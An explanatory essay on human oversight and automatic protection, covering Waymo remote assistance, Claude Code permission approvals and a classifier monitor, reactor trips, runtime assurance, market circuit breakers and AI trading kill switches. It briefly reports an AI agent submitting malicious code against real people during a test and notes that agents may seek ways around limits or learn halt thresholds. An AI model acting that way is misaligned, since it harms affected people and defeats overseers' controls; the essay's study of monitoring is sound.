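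Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. It is hard to say how thinly this spread the staff, who answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. If an answer takes 30 seconds, the fan-out formula implies that one person can serve 43 cars only if each car goes at least 21 minutes between requests. If an outage made every car send a request once every 3 minutes, one person could serve only 7 cars.

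The figures of 30 seconds and 3 minutes are invented because the real ones are not public. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles in operation. None of the seven driverless-vehicle companies that a US senator questioned would say how often remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

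The cars were waiting for a free assistant, so a faster connection would have made little difference. Waymo reports a median one-way delay between car and assistant of 150 milliseconds within the United States and 250 milliseconds when the assistant is abroad, which is negligible compared with a two-minute stop.

Growth also contributed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. After December, the company began to revise them to match its current scale. It reduced the number of requests rather than hire enough people for the worst hour, because most of them would have had nothing to do on an ordinary day. Staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out with one decision instead of making hundreds, and an internal alert warns them when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. According to ABC7 News'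 *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager told the hearing that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little guidance, often depend on the same kind of confirmation. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving after enough requests.

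Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. A better test of care is to plant a dangerous command and see how many reviewers catch it.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic classifier, a separate program that judges whether a command is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

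About 17% of testers refused the planted command when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. This looks like Mackworth's decline, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its own product. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match the classifier.

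Anthropic's figures also show that combining the two checks would have helped little. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and it would still have interrupted the user for every command.

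Outside the experiment, Anthropic found that users already began a quarter of interactive sessions with permission requests switched off. In August 2026 it made the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The program goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. These may well be the cases that most need human judgement, but the user will have had less practice at reviewing commands, as Bainbridge would have expected.

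Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety. But plans are also easier to review properly, because they come up less often than commands and describe something the user cares about.

### Whether oversight is becoming harder

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its study *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines how it could become harder to audit a model before its release, monitor it in use and investigate incidents afterwards. The study draws on a literature review, the team's own analysis and 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities.

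AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains that AI systems are taking on longer tasks with more autonomy, so people's trust in them depends increasingly on how good the oversight is. Interviews can identify plausible ways for oversight to weaken, but they don't measure how much it has weakened. Researchers still need to establish which monitoring methods tend to fail together. The testers and the classifier made some of the same mistakes, which is a small example of why this matters.

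Unlike live monitoring, audits and investigations do not have to keep pace with the system. An auditor can delay a release, and an investigator can spend a week on events that lasted a minute, provided someone kept adequate records.

### Where people still do better

There are still good reasons to keep people in the loop. Bainbridge herself called people working without time pressure "impressive problem solvers". Sharma and Pursiainen argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) that AI systems struggle with events outside their training, while people remain better at interpreting context, making moral judgements and seeing a problem in a new way. They add that stress, bias and too much information weaken human judgement in a crisis, so neither people nor machines are enough by themselves.

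They describe four ways of dividing the work in critical infrastructure.

| Mode | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Take no part in routine operation | Balancing a grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Supervise, and override if necessary | Predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve each high-impact action beforehand | Restoring service after a failure |
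| Human in command | Set goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation | Managing a crisis |

The scheme is a proposal in which a real system is expected to combine several modes. The evidence on vigilance suggests caution about keeping a human on the loop, since that person may watch for months with nothing to do. A human in the loop can become a bottleneck, as in San Francisco, or a rubber stamp, like most of Anthropic's testers. A human in command avoids both problems by deciding in advance and for many cases at once. Waymo's switch for marking a blackout works this way, as do the rules in Claude Code that always block certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. Administrators can add their own rules to these.

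Limits set in advance cover only what somebody anticipated, so people also have to be able to refuse. Out-Law News reports that in July 2026 a maintainer (a volunteer or employee who looks after a software project) spotted malicious code from an AI agent and refused to approve it. The agent was one of several that had acted against real people and organisations during a test, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). One success does not show how often maintainers catch such code, but the approval requirement helped because the code could not affect the project until somebody accepted it, which gave the maintainer time to review it.

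A system that needs human approval before it acts must be able to wait safely. A proposed change to a program can sit in a queue for a week without hurting anyone, but a car that stops in an intersection to await approval blocks the road. Stopping may make sense for one car, but it becomes dangerous when many cars do it at once. Before adding a human approval step, designers therefore need to ask what happens if the answer is late for every machine at once.

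Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was acceptable if a process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. She wrote that a process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process.

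## Automatic protection that acts before people can

Automatic protection is a device or rule, separate from normal control, that acts without waiting for a person. It measures a few quantities and forces a preset action when one of them crosses a threshold. The action should bring the system to a safe state, a condition it can enter and remain in without causing unacceptable harm. The reliable automatic response that Bainbridge describes is often a very simple device. A household fuse, for example, is one piece of wire that melts and cuts the power when the current is too high.

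Automatic protection saves time mainly because it doesn't need to diagnose the fault, and because engineers decided how it would respond long before the fault occurred. A fuse, for example, melts whether the cause is a faulty kettle or a nail through a cable.

### A reactor trip, step by step

A reactor trip is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, a design document held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists the conditions that trigger a trip automatically. They include pressure or water level that is too high or too low in certain vessels, and high pressure in the containment building. Designers choose each threshold, or set point, so that the trip comes before the plant reaches a safety limit.

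Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes how one common type of reactor shuts down automatically. When a measurement reaches its set point, a switch sends a signal to two separate sets of logic circuits. Each set opens its own circuit breaker if enough sensors agree. Opening either breaker cuts the power to the mechanisms that hold the control rods above the core. The rods drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction. They are fully in "within a handful of seconds", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*.

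Because the rods need power to stay up, a power failure also shuts the reactor down. The breakers follow the same principle. NRC's *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes a design in which a trip signal cuts power to one device on the breaker and supplies power to another. Either change opens the breaker.

Designers also have to prevent needless trips. The NRC describes a protection system that trips the reactor when any two of its four separate channels reach the set point. A single faulty sensor can't cause or prevent a trip, so engineers can test one channel while the plant is running. If each channel had an independent 1% chance of failing to respond, the chance of at least three failing together, which would prevent a trip, would be about 4 in a million.

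Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises in *Control systems* that a trip should normally stay in force until a person resets it. In the AWS outage, load balancers kept removing healthy machines and putting them back, which added to the load.

### Why protection has to be independent

IEC 61508 is the international standard for safety systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. Under HSE's guidance on applying it, protection should be sufficiently independent of the control system. Designers must account for anything the two share, including power supplies, cable routes, maintenance procedures and staff.

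At the Milford Haven refinery, the control system showed a valve as open when it was stuck shut. A protective device that relied on the same signal would have been wrong too, but one with its own level sensor in the overfilling vessel would not have depended on that signal.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, gives further reasons to keep protection separate from control. Engineers change control software far more often than protection software, and separation lets them do so without disturbing the protection. Separate protection is also easier to check and to secure against attackers. But manufacturers increasingly connect the two systems through a shared network or engineering workstation, and a few run both on the same controller. The association does not reject these designs, which can use different hardware and software internally,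 though it warns that the same team may design, change and maintain both systems, so that one person's misunderstanding affects both.

American nuclear regulations go further and require a backup for the reactor trip system itself. Under the rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, pressurised water reactors must have separate equipment, of a different design, that stops the turbine and starts emergency water supplies if a trip fails. Reactors from two manufacturers also need a second, different way to cut power to the control rods.

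Separate equipment is still vulnerable to people who can switch it off, as the operators did at Chernobyl.

### How often a protective device fails

A protective device may do nothing for years, so it can break without anyone noticing. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of these hidden failures and $T$ the time between tests. At a time $t$ after a test, the chance that the device has already failed is about $\lambda t$, as long as this is small. The average over the whole interval is the probability of failure on demand:

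$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* takes this formula from IEC 61508 for cases where repairs are quick. A device that fails once per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours) has an average failure probability of about 0.4%. A plant that needs the device once every ten years can expect to find it broken about once in 2,300 years. Testing every three months would reduce the average failure probability to about 0.1%.

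The example device fails about 1 time in 230. By comparison, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action about 1 time in 10. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might reduce this to 1 in 100.

Tests help only with the faults they can find. HSE illustrates this with invented failure rates for a valve that fails dangerously 0.016 times a year on average, in a plant that shuts down for a full test every four years. The valve's average failure probability is 3.2%. Partly closing the valve every three months, which is possible while the plant runs, reveals just over half of the failures and lowers the probability to 1.5%. Doing this every hour would lower it only to 1.4%, because the remaining faults show up only in a full test.

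The formula also works only when emergencies are rare. If a plant needs its protection every week but tests it once a year, an emergency will probably reveal a fault before a test does.

Adding a second device reduces the risk, but failures with a shared cause limit the benefit. If two of the example devices failed independently, both would be broken only about 1 time in 39,000 when the plant needed them. But they may share a design flaw, or the same technician may have calibrated both wrongly. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) shows how the standard's formulas include it through a factor $\beta$, the share of failures that affect both devices at once. If $\beta$ is 5%, the pair fails about 1 time in 4,100, and shared causes account for about nine-tenths of that risk. A third identical device would barely reduce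 the risk from shared causes.

RVS's *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* points out that the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) was designed mainly for hardware, which fails between tests and gets repaired. Software fails on particular inputs rather than by wearing out, so a better model gives it a fixed chance of failure each time it has to act. Testing the same software more often does not reduce that chance. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment and would presumably miss a similar share if the experiment were repeated. That rate applies only to commands like those in the experiment.

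### Handing over to a trusted backup

An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, so it needs another form of automatic protection. Runtime assurance lets a complex, unverified controller run the system but switches to a simpler, trusted one when danger is near.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the most common arrangement, the Simplex architecture. A monitor checks for an approaching violation of a safety limit, while a backup controller continuously computes a safe response. A switch selects whether the main or backup controller's commands reach the machine. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a related arrangement, in which a secondary controller based on the older 747 runs alongside the complex main one and keeps the aircraft within the 747's limits.

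The switch has to hand control to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse robot towards a wall at 4 metres per second. The backup takes a quarter of a second to start, then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The robot travels 1 metre before braking and 4 metres while braking, so the switch must act at least 5 metres from the wall. If a wet floor halved the braking, the robot would need 9 metres. With the switch set at 5 metres, the robot would hit the wall at about 2.8 metres per second. A 9-metre setting would be safe on both floors, but it would interrupt the robot more often on a dry floor.

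Engineers usually have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe, which rules out some effective controllers. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced that proof with checks made while the system runs. They proved that the method is safe and applied it to neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft. The networks occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide. As with any such proof, the guarantee depends on how well the mathematical model matches the real aircraft.

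Runtime assurance is harder when the untrusted part is the machine's perception. If a car's vision software misses a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the same software will miss them too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this problem by applying the Simplex idea to perception. The backup should use different algorithms or sensors, because copies of the same learned component can share design faults.

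### The F-16 ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is one of the best-tested examples of runtime assurance. Its untrusted controller is usually the pilot. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn or become disoriented, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flights into terrain and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these.

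Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path meets the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The manoeuvre is always the same, so engineers could test it thoroughly. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee whom the system saved after he lost consciousness.

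According to Air Combat Command, the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. A more cautious setting would leave more room for error but would take control from pilots who were deliberately flying low.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the F-16's manufacturer, credits the system with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014, probably as of an earlier date. Neither count shows how often the system failed to prevent a crash or activated unnecessarily.

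A crash off Taiwan in January 2026 showed how the failure of a shared component could disable both a pilot's instruments and such protection. The pilot had reported a mission computer fault that prevented him from seeing his flight path or altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. His aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, because it is difficult to install on older F-16s with analogue flight controls. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) that people should not blame the crash on the missing system alone. Auto GCAS uses data from the mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

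Other forces still consider Auto GCAS worth adopting. The US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### How a five-second pause stopped the flash crash

Stock exchanges use automatic protection too, usually a pause in trading. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reported their investigation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

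In an already nervous market, a fund manager's computer program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the regulators' findings. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Too few buyers wanted to keep the contracts, and traders passed about 27,000 of them among themselves in roughly 15 seconds.

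Stop orders then made the fall much faster. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price drops to a chosen level, which investors use to limit their losses. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next order, so stop orders can set off a cascade. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010) describes how this happened within about a second. Ordinary selling took the price from just under 1,070 to 1,062. This triggered a stop order for 150 contracts, which lowered the price to 1,060.25 and triggered others that took it to 1,059. Another stop order for 150 contracts then lowered it to 1,056, where there were more stop orders.

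The exchange's software was designed to interrupt such a sequence by pausing trading if stop orders would move the E-mini price by more than 6 points, or about 0.5%. At 2:45:28 it stopped all trades in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still cancel orders or enter new ones, except orders to trade at any price. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

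The five-second pause gave traders and their programs time to place new buy orders, though it was too short for anyone to work out what had happened. According to Drum (2010), the regulators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, as prices rose, so the market recovered without anyone stopping the original seller.

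Duffy was executive chairman of the company that owned the exchange, so he had an interest in praising its software. The regulators' account supports his sequence of events, but nobody can know whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

Individual shares continued to fall because they traded on many exchanges with different rules. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share, orders moved to exchanges that had no such safeguard and often had fewer buyers. The exchange slowed trading in the consulting company Accenture at 2:46:10, but 104 seconds later its shares sold elsewhere for one cent each.

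The US also had circuit breakers, rules that halt trading across the whole market after a large fall. They did not activate because the Dow Jones index of leading shares had fallen by just under 10%, and the threshold at that time of day was 20%.

In June 2010 the SEC, the US stock market regulator, approved a rule requiring every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

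### Knight Capital and the missing limit

Pausing a market does not stop a faulty program inside a trading firm. On 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of uncontrolled trading. The SEC later found that Knight had installed new code incorrectly and activated an old, defective function. The software no longer detected when an order was complete, so it sent over 4 million orders while processing 212 from customers.

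That is about 1,500 orders a second, or 19,000 for each customer order. Even a crude limit on orders per customer could have stopped the program almost immediately, whatever the cause. But Knight's risk-monitoring tool was not connected to the software that sent orders, so it could not block them when the firm exceeded its financial limits, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight kept trading while its staff looked for the fault.

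Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified a related error, according to Compliance Week, but nobody acted on them in time. Knight had not designed the messages as alarms.

SEC Rule 15c3-5 already required brokers to have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders and to block orders beyond preset credit and capital limits. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the Knight case was the SEC's first under the rule, and the firm agreed to pay $12 million. The rule could protect the market only after firms had built working limits into their software.

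### When traders rush to beat the halt

China introduced market-wide circuit breakers at the start of 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, trading would stop for 15 minutes if an index of large companies rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell by 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Investors used the halt to prepare to sell, because they feared that the second halt would trap them in the market. When trading resumed, the index reached the 7% limit in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016).

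Three days later it happened even faster. SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016) reports that the first halt began at 9:42 a.m. Trading would have resumed at about 9:57, and by 9:58 the market had closed for the day, according to Inquirer's *Chinese stock markets suspended for day after shares fall 7%* (2016). The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) called the rule the shortest-lived in the history of trading on China's markets.

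The regulator said the circuit breakers were not the main reason for the fall but had done more harm than good. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) said the two thresholds were too low and too close together. After the index fell 5%, a further drop of only 2.1% from that level was enough to close the market.

Economists call the rush towards a threshold the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presented a model in which price swings grow sharply as a market-wide halt approaches, making the halt more likely, and found support for this in market data. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the process of finding a price. However, other analysis of Chinese data found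 no magnet effect.

A reactor's threshold does not affect the water pressure, but investors change their behaviour when they know a halt is near. The Chinese circuit breakers therefore gave investors a new reason to sell, much as the relays in Spain helped spread the overvoltage that triggered them. The E-mini pause avoided this problem because it lasted only five seconds, and few investors would rush to sell to avoid such a short halt.

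### Proposals for AI agents in financial markets

The Bank of England is considering whether markets need similar limits for AI agents. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, its deputy governor for financial stability warned that agents might respond to the same events in the same way and make a sell-off worse (Breeden, 2026). The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to simulate this herding.

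Breeden said this work could explore whether markets need guardrails like "circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She did not announce a rule or suggest a threshold. She also considered it unrealistic to rely on a person to check every action an agent takes.

The danger she described is still largely in the future. She said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In April, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had found that firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that members of Parliament had criticised the Bank and another regulator for a "wait-and-see approach". The Bank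 rejected that description.

Regulators could base a market-wide halt on prices, so they would not need to understand the agents. But agents could learn the threshold and try to sell before prices reached it, as Chinese investors did, and they could do so in milliseconds rather than minutes. The Bank's simulations could test for this before regulators choose a threshold.

Breeden also raised the possibility of including public policy goals in the agents' objectives. That might reduce herding, but it would not be independent protection, because a fault in an agent could affect both its goals and its trades.

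### When AI systems can have this protection

Automatic protection needs a measurable sign of danger, an action that is safe at that moment, and a threshold that people can set in advance. AI systems differ widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| What the AI system does | Measurable sign of danger | Safe action | Threshold set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies an aircraft | Predicted path meets the ground | Roll upright and pull up | Yes, from known flight performance |
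| Trades for a firm | Number of orders, money at risk | Block new orders | Yes, though the firm keeps what it has already bought |
| Runs commands on a computer | Files deleted, connections to outside addresses | Block the command | For some commands |
| Writes software or advice | Often none without judging the content | Hold the work for review | Rarely |

Aircraft are among the easier systems to protect automatically, even when the AI system steering them is very complex. In late 2025, US test pilots let an AI system steer an experimental fighter jet away from a simulated missile, according to Defense One (2026). The AI system's decisions may be hard to explain, but engineers can measure the jet's height and speed and know how quickly it can climb.

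Software agents also do many things that a simple device can count. A company could give a purchasing agent an account with $500 in it and no credit. No programming error, misunderstanding or instruction from a stranger could then make the agent spend more. The limit has to apply to the total, because a limit of $500 per purchase would still allow a hundred purchases. It also has to be outside the agent's control, because a limit the agent can raise is not independent protection. Some agents can look for ways around even a limit they cannot change.

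Other harm depends on what an output means. A security flaw can look like ordinary code, and false medical advice can be as fluent as good advice. No instrument measures meaning directly, so the monitor has to be a person or another AI model, and it will miss some harmful outputs and block some harmless ones. Suppose an agent runs 100,000 commands a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 89% of dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop about 9 dangerous commands and 1,000 harmless ones. Staff might then relax the threshold to get their work done, and the monitor would miss more dangerous commands.

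Using a second AI model as the monitor also creates a risk of common-cause failure. If both models come from the same developer or learned from similar data, they may both miss the same danger.

Thresholds for AI systems can also become outdated quickly. A limit of 50 outside connections an hour may be generous for an agent that searches a few websites but far too low for a newer one that handles a whole research project. If staff raise the limit to 5,000 so the newer agent can work, that agent can do far more damage before the automatic protection acts, even though the protection is as reliable as before.

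Blocking a single command is usually safe, but stopping an agent in the middle of a task may not be. An agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases could leave some in the old one and some in the new. If the company's other programs keep using both, the damage can grow after the agent has stopped.

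## How systems lose function in a chosen order

Stopping an AI agent halfway through moving customer records can do harm, and so can letting it continue. Engineers often look for an option in between, such as letting the agent finish its current record but giving it no new ones. *Graceful degradation* means losing function step by step in a chosen order, so that the most important functions last longest.

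### From full service to a reduced mode and back

Suppose an online shop takes orders, shows reviews and recommends products. Its engineers rank these functions, with orders first. They define reduced modes, such as one that shows everybody the same list of bestsellers instead of personal recommendations. They also decide which conditions make the shop enter or leave each mode, and they practise switching both ways.

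The ranking helps only if the important functions can work without the others, as arc42 points out in *Feature degradation*, a page from a guide to software quality. If the shop's checkout page waits for the recommendation service before it loads, switching off recommendations also stops orders.

The threshold for restoring a function has to differ from the threshold for switching it off. Suppose recommendations use 20% of the shop's computing capacity, and software switches them off when total use reaches 90%, which lowers use to 70%. If the software restored recommendations whenever use was below 90%, it would restore them at once, bring use back to 90% and switch them off again, over and over. If it waited until use fell to 60%, restoring them would bring use to only 80%.

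Restoring functions can also create extra demand. After a long power cut, fridges and heaters that normally run at different times all start together, so a street may draw more power in the first few minutes than it did before the cut. Engineers who rehearse only the switch to the reduced mode will not discover this. According to Woods, some operators of large digital services welcome small failures, even at busy times, because staff learn from them which functions to preserve and how to recover the rest.

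### Load shedding on a power grid

A grid can degrade gracefully through under-frequency load shedding, which came too late in the Spanish blackout. Relays disconnect customers in steps as the frequency falls below its normal 50 Hz, ideally before power plants disconnect to protect their machinery.

In continental Europe, the EU's 2017 network code on electricity emergency and restoration requires relays to start disconnecting demand when the grid's frequency falls to 49 Hz. By 48 Hz, they should have disconnected about 45% of demand, in at least six steps.

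The speed of the fall depends on the size of the shortage and on the energy stored in the spinning generators. Let $\Delta P$ be the shortage as a share of demand, and $H$ the number of seconds for which the stored energy could meet that demand. The frequency then changes at about

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{50\,\Delta P}{2H}\ \text{Hz per second}$$

If a grid where $H$ is 5 seconds suddenly loses generation equal to 13% of demand, the frequency falls by 0.65 Hz a second and reaches 49 Hz after about 1.5 seconds. If the grid's relays disconnect 5% of demand at 49 Hz and another 8% at every 0.2 Hz below that, the first step reduces the shortage to 8%, which slows the fall to 0.4 Hz a second. Half a second later, at 48.8 Hz, the next step eliminates the remaining shortage. These figures exclude the relays' delay and any extra output from other plants.

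If the grid had lost 21%, it would have needed one more step, at 48.6 Hz. Nobody has to estimate the loss, because a larger loss takes the frequency past more thresholds and so triggers more steps. The steps also prevent relays from disconnecting too many customers, which could push the frequency above 50 Hz and raise the voltage.

The ranking of customers is crude because a relay usually disconnects a whole local line, with its homes, shops and traffic lights. Planners can protect a hospital only by leaving its line off the list or giving it a generator. The list can also become outdated. A suburban line that drew 10 MW at noon when it was put on the list may supply 3 MW to the grid at that hour once enough roofs have solar panels. Disconnecting it would then add 3 MW to the shortage.

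### Switching off features in an online service

An online service can choose more precisely what to give up. Meta, the owner of Facebook, does this with a system called Defcon (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023). Developers define "knobs" that switch off or simplify features, and Defcon automatically tests how much capacity each knob frees and how it affects the product. When demand surges or servers fail, operators gradually turn off the less critical features. Meta has used the system during worldwide surges in demand.

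The tests matter because developers can misjudge how much server capacity a feature uses. Hiding a list of suggested friends frees very little if the servers still compute the list. Operators who learn this in advance will not waste time on the wrong knob in an emergency. They still have to notice the overload and decide to act, so their supervisory delay slows the response.

Software can also reject excess work without an operator. In *Rajomon* (2025), each request to an online service carries tokens, and each part of the service sets a price in tokens and drops requests that carry too few. The parts send each other their prices along with ordinary requests and replies. In tests under heavy load, this reduced the delay of the slowest requests by 78% and completed 45% more useful work than the best existing methods. The tests used at most 140 processor cores, whereas a company like Meta runs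 millions of servers. Engineers still have to rank the functions by deciding how many tokens each kind of request receives.

### Air France 447

A machine can keep working in a reduced mode and still leave people with a problem they cannot solve in time. Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators recovered the flight recorders 23 months later. The BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, used them to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

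The Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and the automatic control of engine thrust disconnected. The flight computers switched from "normal law" to a reduced mode called "alternate law". In normal law, the computers stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the aeroplane stalls, which means its wings lose much of their lift. The version of alternate law that the computers selected lacked this protection.

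The switch was reasonable, because computers acting on false speeds could have issued dangerous commands. The aeroplane still responded correctly to the controls, and in this mode it tended to stay level unless a pilot or strong turbulence disturbed it. The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which relied on setting a suitable pitch (the angle of the nose) and thrust.

The captain was resting, so two copilots had to deal with the problem. One flew the aeroplane while the other tried to identify the fault.

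| Time after autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 15 seconds | The copilot flying has raised the nose sharply, and the other has said they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins |
| Under 1 minute | The aeroplane is outside the range in which it can fly normally |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aeroplane falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
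| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aeroplane hits the sea |

The copilots knew almost at once that the speeds were wrong, but neither called for the procedure. The screen meant to help them diagnose faults listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but no message identified the faulty speed measurements. Another warning sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

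The stall warning also misled them. It stopped after 54 seconds although the stall was getting worse, because the computers rejected readings of the wings' angle to the airflow when the measured speed was below 60 knots. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice after it restarted, the copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the warning stopped.

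The BEA found causes beyond the actions of these two pilots. Crews in earlier incidents had also failed to apply the airspeed procedure and tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false. Those flights had stayed close to their intended paths, so the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators considered the procedure an adequate safeguard. The procedure assumed that a crew would steady the aeroplane before diagnosing the fault. A surprised crew that failed to steady it had little chance of diagnosing the fault.

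A mode that automatically held a safe pitch and thrust might have given the copilots time to think, since all their speed displays were correct again, at least temporarily, within about a minute. Freezing the last settings would not have been enough, because the crew had just slowed down and the thrust setting was 84%, while level flight required 95%. BEA recommended training for every reduced mode and asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the wings' angle to the airflow.

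### When stopping is safe

An aeroplane has to keep flying, but a lift can stop between floors and keep its passengers safe for a while. Engineers call a design *fail-safe* if a fault brings it to a safe state, and *fail-operational* if it keeps working despite a fault. A fail-operational design usually costs more because it needs a second way to do the job.

Dependence can turn a system that people can safely stop into one that has to keep running. Suppose a hospital introduces an AI system that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations. In the first year, its pharmacists can still do the checks themselves, so stopping the system only slows their work. Five years later, the hospital has half as many pharmacists, and few of them have checked a prescription by hand. The software is the same, but if it stops, patients must either wait for their medicine or receive it unchecked.

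*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a similar problem in British finance, where about three-quarters of firms in a 2024 survey were already using AI. A firm may have an accurate, fair and well-documented model but no rehearsed way to continue if the supplier changes or withdraws it. Preparing for this often falls between the team that checks whether a model is fair and the team that plans for outages. British rules already require financial firms to set a limit on disruption to each important service and to show that they can stay within it. Shelby proposes applying these rules to AI and planning an explicit fallback.

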